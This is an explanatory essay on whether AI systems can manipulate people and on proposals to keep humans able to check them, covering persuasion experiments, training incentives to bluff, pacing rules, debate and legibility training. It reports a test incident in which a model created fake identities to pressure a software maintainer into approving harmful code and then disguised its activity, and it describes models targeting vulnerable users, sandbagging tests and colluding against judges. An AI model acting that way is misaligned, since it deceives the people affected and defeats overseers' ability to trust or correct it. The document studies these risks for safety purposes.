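The most straightforward reason a system would manipulate people is that someone instructs it to. A company might tell its chatbot to keep customers from cancelling, or a government might use one to spread propaganda. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model they tested would use manipulative tactics when prompted to. This doesn't require recursive self-improvement or a hostile goal, and the operator might fully understand a system that its users cannot follow.

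A system could also have aims of its own. If Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is right, manipulating the people who could switch the system off might serve many different aims. Auditors may find such a plan hard to recognise. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may use different concepts from people, and may not have separate ones for a person's beliefs and preferences. Its plan might then not look like a plan to influence anyone, even if it had that effect.

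Training can give a model an incentive to manipulate people even if nobody intended it. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers that people approve of, whether or not they are good. As long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, the answers they approve of are mostly the good ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest that models may sound authoritative even when they are wrong partly because raters favored confident language.

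Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested a more direct version of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with nearly everyone else, so an auditor who sampled a few conversations could easily have missed it. Extra safety training sometimes helped, but in some cases it led to subtler manipulation. A language model simulated the users, so the experiments don't show how well the manipulation would work on people.

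A successor need not inherit its builder's goals, but if every generation trains on approval, every generation gets the same incentive afresh.

A model's incentive to bluff grows as people lose the ability to judge its work. Suppose a model can't solve a problem. It scores 0 for admitting this, 1 for a wrong answer that the rater accepts, and −1 for a wrong answer that the rater catches. If raters catch 90% of wrong answers, bluffing scores an average of −0.8, and training teaches the model to admit failure. If they catch only 10%, bluffing scores an average of +0.8, and training teaches the model to bluff.

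## How well do AI systems persuade and manipulate people in experiments, and is there a limit?

People who discuss politics with an AI system often can't tell good answers from bad ones, which makes bluffing effective. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) fact-checked what human and AI persuaders told people in thousands of conversations. The share of false claims a persuader made had almost no connection with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned about as much from false claims as from true ones.

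### AI against expert persuaders

The fact-checks were part of a larger set of four experiments that compared how well people and AI systems persuade, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, a listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The persuader was a person or a frontier model, and nobody told the listener which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is the difference in points between its listeners' final ratings and the control group's, after adjusting for their starting views.

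The human persuaders came from four groups: ordinary people recruited online, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from the world championships, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had already held about 10,000 such conversations at work. The canvassers received the topics a week in advance, and the debaters practised on real listeners first. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

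The AI systems beat all four groups. In the first two experiments, they moved listeners by an average of 13.9 points. The AI systems led the debaters by 6.0 points in the first experiment and the canvassers by 5.9 points in the third. No individual human persuader did better than the AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues then coached the debaters. A training tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. After the coaching, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

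In the fourth experiment, listeners decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for it between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. This shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say they believe, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is an easy decision to influence.

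### What happened when the AI slowed down

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI systems to the speed and message length of the debaters in the first experiment. This test is directly relevant to premise 1.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before a message | Points behind the full-speed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
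| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Full-speed AI | 294 | less than 1 second | – |

The slowed AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, allowing for rounding in the table. If the AI had been winning because it understood people better, it should have kept some of its lead when it wrote less. The result is direct evidence that the lead came from how much the AI could write.

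Other measurements support this explanation. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Slowing the AI also took about 12 points off listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and of how much they had learned, but only about 7 points off their ratings of how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect that AI was more persuasive than people.

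However, the researchers changed speed and length together, so the test can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show that skill is unimportant, since an AI that ties with coached debaters from the world championships while writing 55 words at a time is already a very good persuader. The AI might also have done better with a strategy suited to short messages, because the researchers told it to rely on providing information.

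It is also unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might strengthen the case a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include one that suits a particular listener. People might also take a large number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. If so, the persuasion would be closer to manipulation, because people would be responding to the number of claims instead of evaluating them.

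Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds. A listener could understand each claim but couldn't look them all up during the conversation, so understanding them isn't much protection against false ones. This is a small-scale version of the problem of too much output, and it gives premise 4 some support without any recursive self-improvement.

### Do manipulative tactics work?

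Most of those claims could have been fair attempts to inform people. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation specifically, in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The model had a hidden goal, such as getting someone to oppose a policy, put more money in the riskier of two funds or prefer one of two food supplements.

The researchers told one version of the model to use particular manipulative tactics. They gave another version a hidden goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI.

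This design separates how often a model uses manipulative tactics from how often they work. In the public policy studies, the researchers checked the model's replies for eight such tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. They found at least one in 30.3% of replies with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% without them, so a hidden goal was sometimes enough to produce manipulation.

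If the tactics were what changed people's minds, the version that used them over three times as often should have been more effective. On public policy it wasn't. Both versions influenced people's beliefs and their willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two. The results were less clear in the other fields:

- **Finance.** The manipulative instructions helped the model strengthen views that people already held. They did not help it change people's minds or get them to invest a bonus.
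- **Health.** The model with manipulative instructions changed more people's minds than either the other version or the cards. The version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views.

Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged others or made the person doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and cause and effect could run the other way. For example, a model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

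The studies are good evidence that a model can't manipulate people more effectively just by using more tactics from a list. They are weaker evidence about a system that learns which tactics work on whom and drops the others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on simulated users, and those models learned which users to target.

Results from one country may not apply elsewhere. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy studies, they were more willing to sign petitions and donate money, even though the model strengthened their beliefs less.

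### Hidden aims in ordinary use

Other experiments have given chatbots hidden aims. Smith and colleagues describe one by Sabour and colleagues, in which chatbots steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told what tactics to use. In another, by Shen and colleagues, chatbots with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs in the short term during everyday requests for advice. When Smith and colleagues tested an early version of their own manipulative chatbot on 12 people, though, its manipulation was often so obvious that they had to tone it down for the main experiment.

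In these studies, people had already agreed to discuss the subject on which the chatbot was meant to influence them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, some participants were switched, without knowing it, to a version with a hidden instruction. This version argued against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

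Another group used the normal chatbot throughout. At the end, some of its members had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is too small to distinguish from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation changed it by 21 points. These points measure the share of people who support the policy, so they aren't comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' ratings. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert argument had a small but detectable effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

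One reason was that the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income, which it mentioned in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the group it was trying to influence. After five weeks, the subject had never come up for two-thirds of that group. The researchers then added economic news stories and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% still had not encountered the subject by the end.

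The covert messages also had little effect on the people they reached. Velez and colleagues estimate that it was about a fifth the size of the open conversation's effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments, but changed their views no more than others did. The sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in a typical open one. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that the amount of information matters.

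The comparison makes covert argument look somewhat weaker than it is, because people answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, while some of the covert messages were weeks old. But even among people who'd had an opening in the previous 24 hours, the effect of covert argument was less than a third of the open conversation's.

Participants who used the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say it seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to have the chatbot raise the subject more often or argue harder, and either would make the attempt easier to detect.

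### The fake accounts

In July 2026, an AI system tried to manipulate someone who had not signed up for an experiment. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cybersecurity test in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

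*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of the model's replies to a maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainer refused to approve the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

A group of fake supporters exploits the mistake that Levy and colleagues modelled, in which people treat coordinated reports as independent. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to UK AISI, it acted to complete its task, and the maintainer's approval would have helped it do so.

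According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led it to believe that it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the challenge. But it also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed.

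The model may not have believed that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the exercise. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other companies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes separate simulations in which an OpenAI model also created fake identities.

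The incident is evidence that current models will sometimes try to manipulate people to complete a task, but it is weak evidence of how well they do it. The one well-documented target, a maintainer, was able to refuse because they could judge the code themselves. If the code had been too complicated for anyone to understand, the maintainer would have had to decide how far to trust the accounts recommending it.

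### The case for a ceiling

The target's reading speed limits how much text an AI can use to persuade them. Brysbaert found that people read 238 words a minute on average, or about 3,300 words in 14 minutes. In a typical conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the full-speed AI already sent about 1,800 words (six messages of 294 words). Twice that would be more than the person had time to read, so a model that writes a hundred times faster than a person can't use that speed on a single reader.

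Adding more claims also seems to bring diminishing returns. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasiveness against the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, another doubling from 37 claims to 74 would add only about 2.6 points. This rough extrapolation assumes that the quality of the claims stays the same.

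Making models larger may not help much either. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 study led by Hackenburg, which found that size was not one of the main ways to make models more persuasive, and that the amount of factual information they gave mattered more. But Velez and colleagues note that the same study found extra training can make models more persuasive. So even if there is a limit to what size alone can achieve, models could still become more persuasive in other ways.

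The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither group of persuaders had any detectable effect on a new donation. Fading matters less if someone only has to be persuaded for a moment, such as a maintainer who approves harmful code and regrets it a month later.

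None of these experiments included a rival AI or human opponent to answer the persuader's claims, whereas people outside the laboratory hear from more than one side. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, competition makes people harder to mislead, so an experiment with a capable opponent might find a much smaller effect. Competition would protect people less if both sides relied on models from the same company. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company could favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

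The experiments also relied on paid volunteers, and most people don't spend 14 minutes debating policy with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, even though the midterms were weeks away. They think experiments that guarantee a persuasive conversation probably overstate the risk to democracies.

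That is a reasonable conclusion about elections, but it applies less well to premise 4. An engineer who asks an AI system whether its design is safe has already raised the subject on which the system might try to mislead them, and may have to keep talking to it for as long as the job lasts.

Finally, everyone communicated by text. A human expert might do better face to face, where rapport and reputation count for more. But an AI could also speak or appear on video, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found political messages only slightly more persuasive in video than in text. It isn't clear whether human experts or AI would gain more from communicating in these other ways.

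### Why averages can mislead

An average effect across thousands of people is a poor guide to the chance of finding one person who will agree. An election campaign needs to persuade many people, but a system trying to get harmful code approved may need only one. A single approval from the maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted could have sent the code to everyone who used the project.

Suppose a system approaches 50 people who could each give it what it wants, and each has an independent 5% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one of them agrees is:

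1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

A persuader that fails 95% of the time would therefore probably succeed overall.

This calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. Suppose that each person also has a 10% chance of raising the alarm, and that one alarm stops all further attempts. The system succeeds only if someone agrees before anyone reports it, which has a chance of at most 5 / (5 + 10), or one in three, no matter how many people it approaches. The system could improve its odds by choosing targets who are unlikely to report it, or by using a new identity each time so that one alarm doesn't stop the rest. Mythos 5 considered using a new identity after the challenge to its code.

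The evidence is mixed on whether knowing more about a person makes it easier to persuade them. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while the 2025 study led by Hackenburg found only small gains from personalisation. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of personalisation. A short profile also contains much less than an assistant could learn from months of someone's emails, worries and habits.

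A long relationship might help a system in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, but the persuaders and listeners in their experiments were strangers. They also don't know whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading or make it grow. Velez and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this. It found no clear sign that the effect grew over eight weeks, but their chatbot could raise the subject at most once in a relevant conversation and was told to avoid suspicion. A more determined manipulator could spend months earning someone's trust before using it once. The small network that Dezfouli and colleagues trained did something similar over ten rounds of an investment game.

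The average effects are therefore a better guide to mass persuasion than to the risk of AI swaying a few well-placed people. But there is no good evidence yet that AI can reliably sway such people. They may be harder to persuade than paid volunteers because they often know the subject, can consult colleagues and have more to lose by being wrong.

### What these experiments did not test

All of these experiments used models that people can still outperform in some ways. Hackenburg and colleagues collected their data between October 2025 and May 2026, so they didn't test the strongest models available today. Their results don't rule out that a system with a far better understanding of people might beat human experts even at human speed.

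They also leave the central claim of premise 4 untested. The listeners could understand arguments about British policy or a basic income, even if they couldn't check every fact. To find out whether people become easier to manipulate when they can't follow a system, researchers would have to keep the persuader the same and vary how well people could understand its work. Slowing the AI down didn't do this, because it changed how much the AI said. In one possible experiment, engineers would approve or reject designs with the help of an AI that secretly favours the bad ones. Some designs would be simple enough for the engineers to judge for themselves, and others would be too complicated.

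None of the experiments involved a real professional decision or lasted as long as people work with a trusted assistant. Ethics limits how realistic such experiments can be. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements because deliberately harming participants would be wrong, and they told participants the truth afterwards. To test whether an AI could manipulate a safety reviewer over a year into approving something dangerous, researchers would have to use a harmless substitute without the reviewer knowing.

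## What could keep people able to understand, check and resist such a system?

No policy can make premise 1 false, because chips will remain faster than neurons, so the proposals target the later premises. Some would slow the loop in which AI builds AI, or limit how capable the resulting systems become. Others would make AI's work easier to check or help people resist manipulation.

### Slowing the loop

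On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

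They turned to the government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting. Still, The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost".

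Chan and colleagues write that governments could make safety measures a condition of further development, or limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period. Governments would need standardised reports from companies, because outsiders can't see most automated research. They would also need a way to verify that rivals comply, and would have to prepare in advance because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

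Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to limit how fast AI can improve itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would delay great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. His plan would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*.

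A required wait sets a minimum time for each generation. A 90-day wait would act like the three-month minimum in the earlier example, which began to matter at the fifth generation and then allowed four generations a year. A 14-day wait would make no difference until the eleventh generation, more than three years in, and would then allow up to 26 a year. Auditors who need six months to study a model would fall behind under either rule, but much faster under the 14-day one.

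The rule also needs a definition of "much stronger". Otherwise, a company could make a series of small improvements and never have to wait. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December, would start a set waiting period whenever a company changes a frontier model's weights. During that period, the company could not use the model to automate frontier AI research. The bill would also cap the share of compute that the biggest developers use for such research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. But a waiting period tied to changes in weights would not cover agents that improve by rewriting the code around a model.

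Neither plan is sure to become law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals met an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) argues that a moratorium is unlikely because every leading developer in every major jurisdiction would have to agree to it. It proposes requiring human approval before any AI creates or promotes a successor, and before any change to the training process or to the tests that the next model must pass. The plan also includes several layers of monitoring. When Ginns and colleagues tried the plan on five imagined incidents, it stopped three before they took effect.

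Human approval protects people only if the person approving understands what they are approving. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, imagines a research chief who has barely finished reading an AI-written report on the next model when another arrives. That person might approve everything to keep up, as reviewers at the software company increasingly approved changes without comment. Approval would slow the loop more reliably if reviewers had to reject whatever they could not understand. The AI company would then advance no faster than its reviewers could learn, and it would face pressure to relax the rule whenever a competitor had none.

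### Limiting how far AI gets ahead

A slower loop could still end in a system that nobody understands. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, with proof of sufficient safeguards required before each step up. They wrote that even with a perfectly aligned system, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

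A limit needs a measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Suppose a text continues with two tokens, and the model had given the first a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. The calculation is:

1. Multiply the probabilities: 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16.
2. Take the square root, because there are two tokens: 1/4.
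3. Turn the result upside down: the perplexity is 4.

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model might have given both tokens a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. That is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. The difference compounds, so for every ten tokens, the model with the lower loss gives the actual text about ten times as high a probability.

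Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. This has an advantage over limiting chips, because it would also restrict gains from more efficient algorithms, which lower loss too. Companies could also reach the limit soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. If companies set the limit 0.05 below today's level, OpenAI would reach it in about four months at the new pace, compared with more than two years at the old one.

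Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected to relying on loss alone. His first objection is that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, compares the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

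| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four.

Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat by making a model's loss worse while barely weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the company makes the model give such tokens a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. That adds about 0.1 to the loss, enough to cancel more than four years of progress at the old pace, but the model can still do almost everything it could do before.

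Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give a model aims nobody intended. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

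These objections are strong if loss is the only limit but weaker if it is one of several, which is closer to what Pachocki proposed. He acknowledged that loss does not reflect later training and is hard to compare across companies. Larsen and colleagues conclude that even a simple limit on perplexity would be good, though other ways of pacing would be better.

Perplexity has another drawback as a measure of the gap between AI and people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that people were already worse at predicting the next token than a small model of the time. People fell behind at this task long before AI could do most of their work, so no particular perplexity marks the point at which AI becomes too capable for people to follow. Someone would have to choose the limit by looking at what models can do. The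 Rupture Brief adds that OpenAI's essays name no outside body to check compliance. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks that "evolving limits" amount to no limits.

Even an effective limit would not close the bandwidth gap. A company could run a million copies of a model just within the limit, and they would produce far more than people could read.

### Training AI to write for a weaker checker

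If people can't slow AI down to their own pace, they might still train it to produce work they can check. Ordinary training can do the opposite. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to get school mathematics problems right and found that people had more trouble checking its solutions. They then tried a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

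1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and the game starts again.

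Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time to check the solutions also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgements. This is good evidence that a model can learn to write solutions that are easier to follow.

The model trained this way gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained for correct answers alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. A company racing its competitors might refuse to accept that loss. The sneaky prover also became skilled at deceiving people, who got worse at judging its solutions.

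The bigger limitation is that the verifier needs problems with known answers. Without them, training would teach the prover to be convincing even when it is wrong. School mathematics has many such problems, but there may be no known answer for judging a proposal for the next stage of AI research.

### Debate before a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and that only the winner earns a reward. The judge doesn't need to find the flaw in a bad argument, because the opposing system has an incentive to point it out.

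Debate could greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. Suppose an AI's argument that a design is safe has a million steps. The AI divides the argument into ten parts, and its opponent chooses the part it thinks is wrong. They then repeat the process with that part. After six rounds, only one step is left, and the judge can check it. If the opponent can't win by disputing any step, the judge has some reason to believe the whole argument.

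The best-known experiment is Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a long story, but the judges answered questions about it without seeing it. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests persuasive skill is less dangerous when both sides have it.

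But these judges lacked information, and premise 3 is about judges who lack ability. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with AI models as judges. Debate always worked better than listening to one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, debate also worked better than having the judge answer alone. When judge and debaters had the same information, the results of that comparison were mixed.

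A dishonest debater could also make its argument too tangled to attack, for example by dividing a false claim into a thousand plausible parts, so that its opponent knows one must be wrong but cannot find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), in which the opponent only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can then win without much more computation than a dishonest one needs. The proof requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that small errors in those estimates must not change the conclusion, and nobody knows how many real arguments meet that condition.

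Debate also assumes that the two sides really compete. Two copies of one model may miss the same errors, and they could cooperate against the judge if they shared a goal that outweighed winning.

### Helping people notice and resist manipulation

If people have to listen to a system they can't understand, warnings may still help them resist manipulation. In an experiment by Smith and colleagues, labels that exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics cut its influence by 78%. On a scale from 0 to 100, people moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's hidden objective without the labels and 3.3 points with them.

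The labels sharply reduced people's trust in the chatbot's good intentions but had a smaller effect on their willingness to act on its advice. Even with the labels visible, people did not push back at all in about 40% of their messages, and they questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%.

The 78% is also more than a real product could achieve today, because the chatbot planned each tactic before it wrote, and the interface read the plan instead of having to detect manipulation. Smith and colleagues had first tried to detect tactics from the conversation alone. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the researchers agreed at only 0.35 to 0.49, and an AI classifier agreed with them at 0.01 to 0.11. If a system hid its plans, the interface could not reliably show users which tactics it was using.

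Limits on the speed and length of an AI's messages can be applied without first detecting manipulation. The slowed AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment sent about 55 words every 92 seconds. An average reader needs 14 seconds to read that, which leaves more than a minute to think or look something up. But the slowed AI still matched the coached debaters, so the limits would remove only the advantage that comes from volume. They would also be hard to apply at work, where an engineer may need a 50-page safety analysis. And they wouldn't stop a system from spreading its argument over many months or accounts.

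Telling people that they are dealing with an AI seems to do little by itself to make the AI less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans policy messages written by AI. Most of those who saw an AI label believed it, but the messages were about as persuasive with the label as without it. Being persuaded equally in both cases is reasonable if people judge an argument by its content.

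Disclosing how a system chose its evidence would probably help more. In the earlier safety review, a reviewer who was wrong about the test approved all 100 designs instead of 60. Companies could require an AI to report every test it ran, including the ones that went badly, or have someone else choose the tests. Reviewers would still need to understand the tests, and someone would have to check that the AI had reported all of them.

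### Manipulation in company safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold for manipulation covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

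OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had been one of four risk categories in the first version, from December 2023. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those measures are aimed at customers who break the rules, and are less suited to a model that manipulates OpenAI's own staff, who would approve its successor.

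OpenAI still has some obligation to examine the problem because it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as did Google and Anthropic. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess.

All such frameworks rely on tests to reveal a dangerous level of ability. Testers usually measure average effects on volunteers, which are weak evidence of whether a system could sway one particular reviewer over a year. A model that recognises the test might also deliberately underperform.

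### Giving up control willingly

All these defences assume that people want to stay in control. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should keep it. Early that month, Altman warned against surrendering decision-making power to advanced AI, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. On November 25, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand such power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should.

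Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The case for handing decisions to an AI is clearest when it has a better record than people. If it diagnosed a disease correctly 99 times in 100 and the best doctors managed 90, a hospital that insisted on following the doctors would harm patients. The same reasoning could apply to one decision after another until people made very few of them. People could lose control this way even if the system could not manipulate them.

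A system's good record is weaker evidence when people can't follow its decisions. Doctors eventually find out whether a diagnosis was right, but a government may wait decades to learn whether an economic plan was wise, and may never know how the alternatives would have turned out. People might also agree to hand decisions over to the system because it had influenced them, and they would have trouble telling that from a free choice if they couldn't follow its reasoning.

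Much depends on whether people can take back decisions they have handed to AI. Someone who lets a car drive itself can take over again if they still know how to drive. A government that had let AI set its policies for twenty years might keep the legal right to overrule it but have nobody left who could tell when to do so.
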